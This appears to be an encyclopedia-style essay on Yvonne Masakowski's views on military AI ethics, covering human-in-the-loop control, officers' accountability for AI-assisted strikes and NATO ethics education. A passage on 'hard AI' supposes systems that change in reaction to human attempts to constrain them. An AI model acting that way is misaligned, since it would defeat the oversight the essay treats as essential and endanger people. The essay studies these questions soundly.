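# Yvonne Masakowski on the ethics of AI in war and the moral education of military leaders

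## Masakowski's career, writings and view of military AI

Yvonne R. Masakowski is a psychologist who supported the US Navy for 27 years, first researching how people work with complex machines and later educating Navy leaders. She taught at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, where officers study strategy, leadership and ethics, and she edited a 2020 collection of essays on how artificial intelligence (AI) may affect war and society. Much of her work concerns officers who must make decisions with the help of AI, and how the armed forces should prepare them. Her remarks on the ethics of AI are short and scattered across a preface, a few chapters and the reports of NATO research groups.

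### Career

The fullest account of Masakowski's training is the editor's biography in her *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2020). She earned a bachelor's degree in experimental psychology at Rutgers University, a master's in psycholinguistics (the psychology of language) at the University of Connecticut and a doctorate in psychology at the City University of New York. The biography also lists a master's degree in philosophy from the City University. Her title line gives this degree as an MPhil, which some American universities award to doctoral students in any field, so the degree alone does not show that she trained in philosophy. She studied biomedical ethics at Yale and has taught ethics and the humanities to graduate students.

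Masakowski researched human factors, the study of how to design equipment around the abilities and limits of its users. According to the speaker's biography in the Naval War College Foundation's *Newport Lecture Series with Dr. Yvonne Masakowski* (2022), she led a group on human performance and technology at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center. She was also associate director for human factors at the London office of the Navy's research arm, and science adviser to the Strategic Studies Group, which worked for the Navy's top officer. Her writing on AI reflects this background, focusing on what a decision-maker can understand, and how fast, with little about algorithms.

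She was an associate professor in the College of Leadership and Ethics at the Naval War College. The Navy set up that department in April 2018 to house a growing leadership curriculum, according to the U.S. Naval War College's *At 1 year mark College of Leadership and Ethics officials talk about teaching officers how to lead*. After she retired, the War College made her a research fellow, and she continued to mentor students in its Ethics and Emerging Military Technology program, a graduate certificate for which officers write a research paper. In one such paper, *An Ethically Assisted Future*, Robinson, a Navy commander, forecasts AI assistants that would advise strategists on ethics. The paper begins with an imagined incident involving a US warship in June 2031. Masakowski says her own book grew out of hours of discussion with students in the program.

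From June 2017 she also chaired a NATO research group on leader development with Brigadier General Matthew Petersen of the UK Defence Academy. NATO planned a London workshop on the group's findings for May 2024, chaired by Montgomery McFate, also of the Naval War College, and Martyn Forgrave, a British colonel. Masakowski is not listed among the organizers. The Foundation still described her as a research fellow in February 2022, but it is unclear whether she holds the fellowship in late 2026.

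### Writings

Her earlier publications include an edited volume, *Decision Making in Complex Environments*, and chapters on combat systems and on cultural competence in multinational forces. The works that bear on AI, ethics and leadership are these:

- A 2016 paper with two co-authors, Smythe and Creely. She cites it in 2020 when she discusses digital cities and the monitoring of civilians.
- A chapter on leading forces drawn from several countries, Masakowski (2017), in *Inclusive Leadership and the Dynamics of Multinational Military Operations*. It came out of an earlier NATO research effort.
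- "Leaders and Ethical Leadership," a chapter in a volume on military leadership development. Her biography has the title without a date. Ethical leadership, or moral leadership, means leading by moral example and judgment, and making subordinates able to do the same.
- Four texts from 2019, which she cites in 2020 on the race for AI dominance and on the military's interest in the technology. The preface to her book opens with a passage of hers from the same year, which urges people "to be at the helm" as AI joins the fight.
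- The preface and opening chapter of the 2020 book, which carry most of what she has published on AI under her own name alone. The chapter runs to 34 pages. The publisher, Emerald, gives away the preface and the first eight of them, and the remarks discussed below all fall within that free portion.
- A public lecture on AI and cognitive warfare, given online on February 23, 2022. Cognitive warfare is the attempt to gain advantage by altering how an opponent's people think and decide.
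- The NATO group's report on leader development, published in September 2022. It runs to 258 pages and sets out the skills that commanders of multinational operations need, ethical reasoning among them.
- A NATO report on cognitive warfare from 2023, also a joint work. It describes efforts to steer an enemy's decisions and to wear down a population's trust in its institutions without open fighting.

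A reader cannot attribute a sentence in the two NATO reports to Masakowski without further evidence. The size of the leadership group is also uncertain. The trade publisher Halldale, in *NATO Award for Report on "Leader Development for NATO Multinational Military Operations"* (2022), counts contributors from ten countries, while the workshop program, the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Leader Development for NATO Multinational Military Operations* (2024), lists experts from six member nations. The leadership report won an Excellence Award from the NATO research panel that oversaw it. The award recognizes the quality of the research but does not make the recommendations alliance policy, because the organization's task is to give NATO and its members science and advice.

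A similar caution applies to the 2020 book. According to a disclaimer on its opening pages, the views in it are those of the editor and contributors and do not represent those of the Naval War College, the Navy or the Department of Defense.

### The 2020 book and its contributors

Emerald published the collection on July 15, 2020. It has eleven chapters, counting the epilogue, by Masakowski and fourteen other writers: philosophers, engineers, government advisers, a Hungarian officer and a professional futurist. Some chapters cover how innovations spread in a crisis, war in space, online privacy and NATO's planning methods. Timothy Demy, a military ethicist and colleague of Masakowski's at the Naval War College, writes on AI and the just war tradition, the body of moral thought on when and how war may be fought.

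The contributors to *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* disagree with one another, so no single chapter represents the book's position, let alone Masakowski's. In her preface, she asks whether AI systems should have built-in ethical rules that would serve as a conscience, but leaves the question open. William Casebeer, a former Air Force intelligence officer, argues in his abstract that an artificial conscience is possible, and that it is morally required if autonomous machines are to work fully alongside soldiers. Pauline Shanks Kaurin and Casey Hart argue instead that even the most sophisticated AI is an instrument of war, on a continuum with swords and chariots, and that it adds no new moral player to the battlefield.

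A third chapter, by John Shook, Tibor Solymosi and James Giordano, takes a position somewhere between these two. They accept that blaming a machine after a misdeed is different from holding it morally responsible, but they still want to program a measure of responsibility into it, through a component that would take part in the shared ethos of a military organization. One could accept both Casebeer's engineering proposal and Shanks Kaurin and Hart's philosophical point, since software that screens orders against moral rules might be very useful and still be a tool. But the two chapters encourage different attitudes in a commander, and one who thinks of the machine as a teammate with a conscience may check it less than one who thinks of it as a complicated sword.

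In 2021 the *Naval War College Review* carried an item under the book's title, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, catalogued as Culora and Masakowski (2021). It is most likely a review by Thomas Culora, with Masakowski's name attached because she edited the book. Culora was the War College's dean of naval warfare studies in 2018, according to the front matter of Demy's *Ethics and the Twenty-First-Century Military Professional* (2018), so this would be a colleague's review, which is weak evidence of how the wider field received the book.

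### In the loop, on the loop, and neither

Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat guards a harbor, and its software identifies an approaching speedboat as an attacker. A human is in the loop if the patrol boat cannot fire until an officer ashore approves the shot. A human is on the loop if the boat fires by itself while the officer watches and can call it off. The boat has full autonomy if the officer cannot stop it after sending it out.

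A lethal autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The patrol boat meets that definition whenever it can fire without approval, even if an officer is watching. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) argues that faster and more capable AI is moving people from approving a system's actions ("in the loop") to supervising them ("on the loop"), and that some people already can't supervise them because their bodies and minds cannot keep pace.

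In her preface, Masakowski reassures readers that, "for the moment," there will be a human in the loop and on the loop to keep AI systems from endangering people. She names the two arrangements together, as if they gave the same protection. But an officer in the loop, who must approve a shot, can prevent it by doing nothing, while an officer on the loop, who can only interrupt, has to notice the error, understand it and act before the gun fires.

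Meaningful human control, a contested standard in the debate, requires that people understand a weapon well enough, and have enough power over it, to answer for its use. A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes a wrong and nobody can fairly be held responsible. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the set of legal rules on conduct in war. Cognitive warfare is a looser term. Small Wars Journal's *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (2025) reports that there is still no common understanding of it, more than a decade after the Chinese military introduced the idea.

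### What she expects from AI

Masakowski wants democratic states to invest in military AI soon, mainly because it would help commanders act faster. Sensors from the sea floor to satellites collect more data than any staff can read. AI networks can sort the data, pick out what matters and recommend a course of action, so that a commander gets from detection to decision sooner. She calls AI a "force multiplier" because it lets the same people and weapons achieve more. She cites September 11, 2001, when by her account it took about 22 minutes to rally a military response. She gives no source for the figure, but she argues that a future attack will leave less time than that. She therefore wants systems that predict events as well as report them, and that can detect hostile intent before anyone acts on it. She also sees civilian uses, from tracking supplies in a pandemic to helping the United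 Nations and the Red Cross manage crises.

The argument from speed has a difficulty, which Masakowski partly sees. AI also shortens the adversary's decision cycle, so it helps cause the same shortage of time that it relieves for the commander. She writes that each advance will leave less time to decide and act while raising the risk to global security. Someone who accepts her premises could equally conclude that states should invest faster or that they should agree to slow some of these systems down. In the opening pages of her chapter, Masakowski argues for faster investment by the democracies and their allies, and also calls for nations to share data and work together.

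Masakowski worries about AI in civilian life at least as much as on the battlefield. She argues that people have grown used to cameras and search engines, and have brought surveillance into their homes with voice assistants. She says these devices monitor "our thoughts," which is an overstatement, since they pick up speech. But her broader concern does not depend on that claim. A government that can combine records of movement, friendships, work and political opinion can put pressure on people who have broken no law. She quotes a writer named Geissler, who in 2019 compared such a system to a panopticon, a prison in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. Her most original suggestion is that in war, an enemy could use the network that runs a digital city's traffic, energy and cameras as a ready-made command grid.

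These fears are hard to reconcile with her own program. A few pages before she warns about surveillance, she asks nations to build a network that detects intent before an attack. Such a network would have to watch many people who intend no harm. She quotes Benjamin Franklin's line against trading liberty for safety directly after urging governments to pool their databases. Her answer to this tension is that designers must align AI systems with the values and ethics of the society that will use them. This principle is hard to fault, but an official could not use it to work out how much monitoring is too much, or who should decide.

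Masakowski is deliberately both enthusiastic and alarmed about AI. Some people see it as the great problem solver and others as a threat to humanity, and she finds "a bit of truth in both perspectives." Her foremost concern is whether AI will reach "total self-awareness" and become a serious danger, but she does not define the phrase. In her chapter she also calls a locomotive "self-aware" when AI lets it monitor and maintain itself, which is a much more modest property. It is also unclear whether self-awareness is the right thing to fear, since a machine with no inner life could do great harm if it were capable enough and pursued the wrong goal.

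Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, treats the same two camps differently. He considers both the fear of runaway machines and the confidence that war is an optimization problem to be distractions from a more immediate danger. He begins with Admiral Hyman Rickover's 1961 remark that a person may delegate responsibility and still have it. Filler's emphasis is better, at least for officers, who have to decide today whether to act on a machine's recommendation. Masakowski's own chapter supports him to some extent, since after the preface she spends far more of her opening pages on data, speed and surveillance than on machines that turn against people.

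In 2020 Masakowski wrote that AI had been "overpromised and underdelivered." That was a reasonable description of many systems then on sale, but it is now dated. By December 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Her practical advice has lasted better. She wrote that nobody can buy a pound of AI and press it like plaster into a crack in the wall; a buyer has to understand the problem and the organization first. One reason she gave for keeping a human in the loop was that AI had yet to master context such as culture and rank.

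## Human judgment and responsibility when officers rely on AI

Masakowski argues in one sentence of her 2020 chapter that a human must stay in the loop because good decisions in war depend on context, and only humans can integrate it, a skill AI "has yet to master."

She also assumes, without saying so, that the person in the loop will have enough time and information to use this ability. If the officer has neither, the machine's weakness with context is still a reason to distrust it, but doesn't show that adding a person makes the system trustworthy.

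### A temporary limit or a lasting reason

The word "yet" ties the argument to the state of the technology. If people belong in the loop because machines handle context badly, that reason no longer applies once machines handle it well. Masakowski's promise in her preface to keep a human in the loop "for the moment" is also temporary. In a 2023 chapter, she and her co-author Sivertsen forecast that machines will at times remove the human from the loop. Forecasting this doesn't mean endorsing it, and the words may be Sivertsen's, but the forecast fits badly with the reassurance in her preface three years earlier.

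Nobody knows how long machines will remain poor at judgments that depend on context. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) still find them deficient, but cite a prediction that AI may be able to make such judgments by 2040.

Other reasons for human judgment would hold even if a machine understood culture and rank perfectly. In Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke's *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast, the philosopher Rob Sparrow says that computers will not feel regret, stand trial for war crimes or explain a soldier's death to a grieving relative. Filler argues from dignity that war between people presupposes some shared humanity, and that an algorithm reduces the enemy to a data point. He grants that people who judge acts by their results may accept this indignity if the algorithm kills fewer people.

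Masakowski's preface and the opening pages of her chapter contain no argument of this kind. She could use Sparrow's, but it would only partly support her position, because the person it requires to answer for a killing could be the admiral who sent the weapon out hours earlier. The context argument requires an officer at the moment of firing, because the situation changes by the minute, but it holds only while machines are poor at judging context. Filler's argument from dignity comes closest to supporting a permanent requirement for a human in the loop, but it is also the most disputed.

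### What an officer can add in 90 seconds

Suppose, using invented figures, that the patrol boat guards a harbor where one in every 100 contacts is hostile. The software flags 95% of hostile contacts and, by mistake, 5% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 contacts, 100 are hostile and 9,900 are harmless, so the software flags 95 hostile boats and 495 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 590 flagged boats, or about 16%, are hostile.

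If the system catches 95% of attackers, a boat it flags is 95% likely to be an attacker only if half of all contacts are hostile. An officer who has heard the 95% figure might assume that it applies to any flagged boat. A flagged boat is less likely to be hostile in a fishing port than in a strait under attack, which supports Masakowski's first premise. This gives less support to her second, because a designer could enter the share of hostile contacts into the software. The officer's advantage has to come from knowing something that isn't in the data, such as that the harbor is holding a regatta that day.

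Suppose the officer has 90 seconds to approve the shot. A radio call could add a lot of information, while studying the radar track will add little because the software has already used it. If 80% of harmless crews answer and only 10% of hostile ones do, a flagged boat that answers is about 2% likely to be hostile, and one that stays silent about 46%. One call would therefore clear most of the false alarms, though even a silent boat is slightly more likely to be harmless than hostile.

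Real operators may add less because of automation bias, which Scharf and Bazzy describe as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems. They also note that time pressure often keeps people from reviewing recommendations properly. One of their examples is Lavender, an Israeli system that scored Palestinians in Gaza by their similarity to known militants. According to the press reports they cite, it initially flagged as many as 37,000 men and had an error rate of up to 10%. If 10% of 37,000 were errors, about 3,700 men would have been flagged by mistake.

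A second Israeli example raises a different problem for Masakowski. In late 2023 the military used an AI audio tool to estimate where Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, was hiding. People inside the military warned that killing him would mean destroying several apartment buildings. Commanders approved the strike anyway, and it killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. The commanders had the relevant context and decided that the target was worth the civilian deaths, though Scharf and Bazzy present this as a case of reliance on AI. Keeping a human in the loop does not protect civilians when that human decides to accept their deaths.

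The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, looks more like a failure of context. It killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter post, relays a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to the investigation, flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. An officer can supply context only if someone has collected it and kept it up to date. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

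### The students' two questions

Masakowski's students put the problem more sharply than she does. They asked whether an officer could face a court-martial, a military criminal trial, for ignoring an AI recommendation or for following one that proves wrong. She says policymakers must address the ethical issues but does not attempt an answer. Existing law provides more of an answer than her chapter suggests.

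An American officer is subject to both international criminal law and the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces. Scharf and Bazzy explain that a war crimes conviction under international criminal law typically requires the accused to have acted purposely or knowingly. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) puts the threshold somewhat lower, at intent, knowledge or recklessness. The Uniform Code reaches further because it also punishes dereliction of duty, which an officer can commit through neglect.

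Courts judge a commander's decision by the information available at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of wanton destruction in northern Norway because he honestly but wrongly believed that military necessity required it.

Suppose, then, that the system recommends firing on an approaching speedboat. There are four possible outcomes:

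- The officer fires, and the boat was hostile. No prosecutor will take an interest. But an officer who fired without checking has still neglected the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Filler compares unquestioning trust in an algorithm to ordering fire on an unverified report. Here luck hides the fault.
- The officer fires, and the boat was harmless. This is the students' second question. An honest mistake is not a war crime, so the more realistic charge is dereliction or negligent killing, and the case would turn on whether it was reasonable to rely on the system. An officer who knew that five alarms in six were false, and fired without a radio call, would have a poor defense. An officer whom nobody had told would have a better one, and investigators should then look at whoever fielded the system without that warning.
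- The officer holds fire, and the boat was hostile. This is the students' first question. A recommendation is not an order, so ignoring it is not disobedience unless a superior has told officers to follow the system. A prosecutor would have to show that the officer neglected the defense of the harbor. An officer with a good reason for waiting would probably escape conviction but might still lose the command. Filler notes that the Navy relieves a captain whose ship has a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin.
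- The officer holds fire, and the boat was harmless. The officer has saved lives, and unless someone reviews the records, nobody will learn that the machine was wrong.

The risks change if the system advises against firing. If an officer overrides that advice and kills a harmless crew, a prosecutor could use the recorded warning as evidence of recklessness. The students' first question covers both kinds of override, but a sensible policy would treat them differently.

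An officer who thinks mainly about their career has some reason to follow the AI's advice. If the advice is wrong, the officer shares the blame with designers, testers and the superiors who approved the system, but an officer who wrongly overrides it takes the blame alone. Filler calls this use of AI a "moral car wash" because it lets leaders feel that a technical process authorized the violence. The armed forces could reduce the temptation by stating that a reasoned override is not in itself an offense.

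The military opened an investigation into the Minab strike in March 2026 and interviewed service members involved, but it had not released the results by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting.

### Whether a machine can break the chain of responsibility

Commanders can also be criminally liable for war crimes committed by their subordinates. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they are liable if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Justice in Conflict traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops had committed atrocities in the Philippines. The doctrine requires that a subordinate has committed a crime, and software cannot commit one. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, argue that the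 doctrine will need to change as militaries adopt autonomous systems.

*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) describes the responsibility gap, which is the difficulty of attributing war crimes to people who have little or no control over how a weapon picks its targets. The article is a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who compares the mistakes of autonomous weapons with those of people and expects machines, free of human bias and emotion, to target more accurately.

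Heller's comparison has some force. When a tired pilot honestly misreads a screen and kills civilians, a criminal court usually has nobody to convict either, and few people conclude that air forces should do without pilots. But that error is limited to one pilot, while a fleet may run the same software on every boat, so a single fault could kill repeatedly before anyone finds it.

In Masakowski's volume, Shook, Solymosi and Giordano trace the gap in responsibility to the way some machines develop. They describe a continuum from "soft" to "hard" AI. People program and control soft AI, and its builder and operator remain responsible for its acts. Hard AI may develop characteristics that nobody gave it. A court would normally look for the people who most probably had custody of the feature that caused the harm. With a hard system, it might find no one, especially if the system had changed in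 reaction to human attempts to constrain it.

Filler rejects that conclusion. He argues that the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of using a weapon, but does not require the weapon to have intentions. Commanders who cannot foresee those effects may not use the weapon, and a commander who releases it anyway is to blame for that decision. Any remaining gap results from an institution's choice.

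This is persuasive for a system that commanders know to be unpredictable, but less so for one that passes every reasonable test and then fails in a way nobody imagined. Justice in Conflict cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's observation that more complex autonomous weapons are more likely to behave unpredictably. Such failures may therefore become more common, and some will be accidents. Even if no individual deserves punishment, a state can still compensate the victims and withdraw the system.

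Shanks Kaurin and Hart use philosophy to reach a conclusion close to Filler's. They set out what a thing would need to be a moral agent in war, and argue that present AI falls short and probably will for some time. Like Masakowski's argument, this one could stop holding as AI improves. Their second argument, that AI lies on a continuum with swords and chariots, does not depend on the current state of AI, but it proves less than they need because the two ends of a continuum can still differ in kind, as midnight and noon do. Even if AI is only ever an instrument, that does not settle which of the people behind it should answer for a particular death.

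Casebeer would use AI methods to build or train a system that can reason about moral issues. Such an artificial conscience might usefully stop the patrol boat from firing on a crew that had raised its hands. It would not help with the 495 false alarms, because once the software has misclassified a fishing boat as an attacker, a moral check that uses the same data will still allow the shot as defense of the harbor. It would also give the officer a second machine opinion to follow or override. Sparrow, in the podcast with Lushenko and Henschke, is hostile to the idea of automating philosophy. But a filter can block plainly unlawful shots without doing philosophy, and the case for building one is the same whether or not it is called a conscience.

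Scharf and Bazzy want courts to close the gap by adapting existing law. They would treat AI systems as "digital subordinates." A commander's duty to train troops would become a duty to make sure that designers and testers had prepared the system properly, and the "should have known" standard would apply. Anyone who knowingly relied on AI in ways that made unlawful outcomes more likely would be liable as an accessory. Scharf and Bazzy prefer these approaches to strict liability, which would punish people without proof of fault.

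The proposal usefully draws attention to the period before a battle, when people have time to think, but it goes too far in counting developers and procurement officers as commanders. Command responsibility rests on the power to give orders and to punish, and someone who buys software for a navy has neither power over the people who use it.

Filler recognizes that insisting on predictability also has a drawback. He argues that a simple system that commanders understand may be ethically preferable to an advanced one they do not. But he also argues that a commander who stays with a slower or less discriminating human process, when a more precise and tightly constrained AI option is available, accepts avoidable harm. These two arguments conflict, and he does not specify how much testing is enough.

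Deciding whether to use the software would require comparing it with human lookouts. If lookouts at the invented harbor caught as many attackers as the software but mistook 10% of harmless boats for hostile ones, only about 9% of their alarms would be real. The software's alarms would be real 16% of the time, which would be a reason to use it.

### Humans under machine direction, and control before the shot

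Masakowski describes a loop in which a machine recommends and a human decides. Military writers often compare such a team to a centaur, with a human head controlling an animal's body. Sparrow and his fellow philosopher Adam Henschke expect more teams to resemble minotaurs, with AI as the head and people carrying out its decisions. Henschke thinks AI will mostly make decisions at the strategic level, above the choice to kill a particular person. Sparrow imagines a local asking a soldier at a checkpoint why he is there. The soldier can only reply that a computer told him to be. Sparrow doubts that this answer would win over the people of an occupied territory.

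Such a soldier could be in the loop for every shot and still have no say in the decision that put him there. The students' first question would also get a harsher answer, because once a superior passes on the machine's plan as an order, a soldier who refuses it is disobeying a human being and needs a stronger defense than distrust of the software.

*Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, a NATO Science and Technology Organization study published in December 2025, provides more precise terms for these arrangements. The study comes from a task group under the same human factors panel as Masakowski's leadership group. It classifies control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), who exercises it (one person or several) and whether they do so directly or indirectly. An officer who approves each shot has direct control in real time. The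 engineers and commanders who set the software's alarm threshold also share control, which they exercise beforehand.

Prior control can matter more than the officer's 90 seconds. If engineers at the invented harbor cut false alarms from 5% to 1% of harmless boats, but the software then caught 90% of attackers instead of 95%, a flagged boat would be hostile about 48% of the time. That is slightly more often than after a failed radio call, and it takes none of the officer's time, though the software would miss five more attackers in every hundred.

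According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the task group lists 17 approaches to maintaining control, from technical design to training, and concludes that control needs attention throughout a system's life. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper that builds on the group's work, adds that how and why humans are involved varies with the system and its use. On that view, Masakowski's rule that a human must be in the loop is too simple, because an approval button is not enough for some systems and may do little good for others.

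Filler also places control mainly at earlier stages, when people test a weapon, set its operating limits and decide whether to authorize it. But the people who set a threshold in March cannot know about a regatta in June. Masakowski's argument from context is strongest here, because someone has to notice that conditions have changed, and for now that is often a person at the scene.

Spreading control among many people makes it harder to say who is to blame. Filler proposes dividing the responsibility in advance. Developers would be responsible for foreseeable design flaws, operators for their judgment of the situation, commanders for authorizing the system's use, and states for the rules that govern it. On the patrol boat, the officer would be responsible for skipping the radio call, and the commander for sending the boat out without telling the officer how many of its alarms were false.

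## Ethics education for military leaders

Filler proposes dividing up responsibility in advance, but this only helps with problems that somebody foresaw. In section 7.6 of NATO's 2023 report on cognitive warfare, Masakowski and Sivertsen argue that armed forces can settle some legal and ethical questions before a war, but that others will arise in combat without warning. Leaders therefore need an education that prepares them to make the right decisions in the moment.

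The questions Masakowski's students raised about courts-martial belong to the first group, because a navy can decide in peacetime whether a reasoned override is an offense. A navy that leaves these questions to an officer's conscience has neglected its own work, however good its ethics courses are.

For the second group, the argument assumes that education improves decisions in situations nobody planned for. A standing rule to hold fire whenever the situation differs from what the planners expected might work as well, though it would sometimes let an attacker through. Officers would still have to recognize that the situation was different, so education would still be useful under this rule, mostly to teach them what to notice.

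The phrase "in the moment" also implies that a person is present. According to the same chapter, machines will at times remove the human from the loop. If a commander sends out a lethal autonomous weapon at dawn and an unforeseen question arises at noon, there may be no one able to answer it. Education can then improve only the decision to send out the weapon, which the commander makes with time to think and the chance to ask for advice.

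### The framework of Masakowski's NATO group

The NATO group that Masakowski chaired with Petersen, Research Task Group 286, tried to set out everything a commander of multinational forces should be able to do. According to the summary that NATO published with the report, the group looked ahead to the operations of 2035. It worked from member nations' accounts of their own leadership programs, academic research and NATO planning documents, and sorted the skills into six domains. The booklet for the later London workshop, from the NATO Science and Technology Organization, lists what falls under each:

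| Domain | What a leader should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | Think strategically, use English, reason about ethics |
| Social | Build trust and consensus, help people work together |
| Personal | Uphold principles, value relationships, cope with ambiguity and setbacks, keep learning |
| Professional | Operate in NATO, military and cross-cultural settings |
| Technological | Understand what technology can do, integrate it, understand the effects of using it |
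| Transformational | Anticipate change, persuade others that it is needed, support and empower them |

Ethics appears in two places. Ethical reasoning is listed as a cognitive skill, alongside strategic thinking and English, which suggests that a school can teach and examine it. Upholding principles is listed as a personal attribute, which is closer to what most people mean by character. Technology has its own domain, and the group also treated ethics and technology as separate themes. No entry connects the two unless "effects" includes moral effects. An officer could therefore do well in both subjects without considering how a false-alarm rate affects the duty to verify a target.

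The summary does not credit the ethics theme to any individual, so it is safest to attribute it to the group. The group recommended a mix of education, training and experience from exercises.

The group based its framework on existing programs and published thinking, not on a comparison of commanders with and without these skills. The framework is therefore a considered statement of what the profession already values. The organizers of the May 2024 workshop set out to test it against the views of leadership experts and to achieve a "partial content validation." Content validation checks whether a list covers its subject properly, so even unanimous approval from the experts would not show whether officers trained on the list make better decisions. The organizers also asked participants to review emerging topics, including AI and lessons from the war between Russia and Ukraine.

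### Law, technical knowledge and character

On the day of the regatta in the invented harbor, the software flags a fast boat heading for the pier. The officer's commander, who championed the system, radios to ask why she has not fired.

If she has studied only the law, she knows that she must do everything feasible to verify the target and may not attack civilians. But if she takes the system's 95% detection rate to mean that this alarm is 95% likely to be real, she may think the software has already verified the target. With technical training, she would know that about five alarms in six are false on an ordinary day, that the figure is probably worse with dozens of racing crews on the water, and that she should call the boat.

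She could have both kinds of knowledge and still not call the boat while her commander is waiting. Calling takes some courage, and so does reporting that evening that the system he championed had been flagging yachts all day. But if she has courage without technical knowledge, she might override the one alarm that was real.

Technical teaching also has to go beyond drill and explain why procedures work. The radio call worked in the earlier example because hostile crews rarely answered. Once attackers learn that answering makes them look harmless, they will answer too. If they answer as often as harmless crews, a reply leaves the chance that a flagged boat is hostile at about 16%. An officer who knows why the call used to work may notice when it stops working. Military educators have begun to address this kind of manipulation. According to Aspenia Online's *The expansion of cognitive warfare,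 and how to cope with it*, the heads of military education at NATO's Conference of Commandants in June 2026 discussed the human mind as a battlespace and treated mental resilience as part of preparing for war.

Kuennen (2023), a US Air Force officer, makes the fullest case for teaching character as well as law and technical knowledge. In *Developing Leaders of Character for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that the Pentagon has directed most of its teaching on responsible AI at senior leaders, product managers and developers, and has neglected the officers who will command teams that use AI. In November 2022 he saw cadets, students, philosophers and airmen in El Paso discuss a case in which a target identification tool had contributed to civilian deaths. They debated for half an hour whether the analyst, the developers, the senior leaders who adopted the tool or the operator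 was most responsible. The debate ended when a young security officer said it was the commander.

Kuennen agrees with the young officer. His legal reason is that commanders exercise force on behalf of the state, and his ethical reason is that officers belong to a profession that serves the public. His practical reason is that AI spreads responsibility over so many people that it makes sense to hold the person with final authority to account. The practical reason is the weakest because it explains why an institution would find it convenient to blame the commander, but not why the commander deserves blame. A commander who received a badly tested system and no warning about it may not deserve blame.

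Masakowski's argument for character is better. It uses psychologist James Rest's model, in which ethical behavior requires sensitivity, judgment, motivation and character. A rule can help with judgment, but it cannot make an officer notice that a situation has a moral side, want to act on it, or follow through. In the harbor example, the duty to verify helps only an officer who suspects that she has not yet done so.

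Kuennen recommends open discussion of AI's risks, practice in real or simulated situations where AI shapes the choices, and regular reminders of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. He thinks click-through computer courses are inadequate. Joseph Blanding makes a similar complaint about the wider force in a 2025 journal issue from the Simons Center, arguing that annual compliance training and occasional classes do not prepare officers for dilemmas in which they have moral reasons to choose either option.

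The evidence for these methods is indirect. Kuennen cites research on classroom discussion of texts, and work from the Oxford Character Project on how reminders help people act on their values. Neither tested officers deciding whether to trust a machine. Practice is the most promising of the three methods because it resembles that decision. Instructors could insert AI failures into a large exercise without announcing them and watch which officers check the AI's output.

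NATO has since published a *Leadership and Ethics Reference Curriculum* (2024), which its members and partners may adapt as they like. Volunteers from seven nations wrote it, and the Stockdale Center at the US Naval Academy led the team, according to the USNA News Center. The team starts from a view close to Masakowski and Sivertsen's, that leaders constantly face ethical dilemmas that precedent and policy cannot resolve.

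The syllabus has 49 modules in four themes, running from the leader's character through ethics and organizations to leadership in the armed forces. Character and virtue come early, just war traditions and the ethics of future conflict are in the second theme, and the law of armed conflict is in the fourth. Emerging and disruptive technologies come last, and no module has AI in its title. If a school taught the modules in order, as the team recommends, officers would get most of their moral education before they studied the technology that may test it. A teacher could easily fix this by using a targeting system as the example in the module on ethical decisions.

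In the foreword, Tom Goffus, then a NATO assistant secretary general, praises the effect of principled leadership on "mission success." Ethical leaders may well be more effective on the whole, but effectiveness is a poor reason to give an officer for being ethical, because when holding fire puts the mission at risk, the same reason favors shooting.

The team warns that the curriculum will fall short unless a country also has an effective personnel and promotion system and a plan for developing instructors. For example, if the harbor commander punishes the officer for her report about the yachts, her colleagues will learn more from the punishment than from the module on personal integrity.

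### Whether ethics education works

The team behind the curriculum assumes, without trying to prove it, that study and practice can develop leaders. A separate NATO project, *Factors Affecting Ethical Leadership*, comes closer to addressing this assumption by studying which qualities go with ethical leadership. In *What characteristics lead to high ethical competence?*, Svensson (2024) describes the project for the Swedish Defence University. Researchers from ten countries took part, and students in higher officer programs in six of those countries answered the surveys. The researchers also built a model of ethical leadership from earlier studies and wrote many training scenarios with moral dilemmas.

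The researchers concluded that the most ethically capable leaders are guided by their own firm moral convictions and can recognize and deal with dilemmas. Sofia Nilsson, a Swedish member of the team, told Svensson that such leaders also show a form of moral courage and believe that their organization shares their values. Results were similar across countries, which makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to one nation's officer corps.

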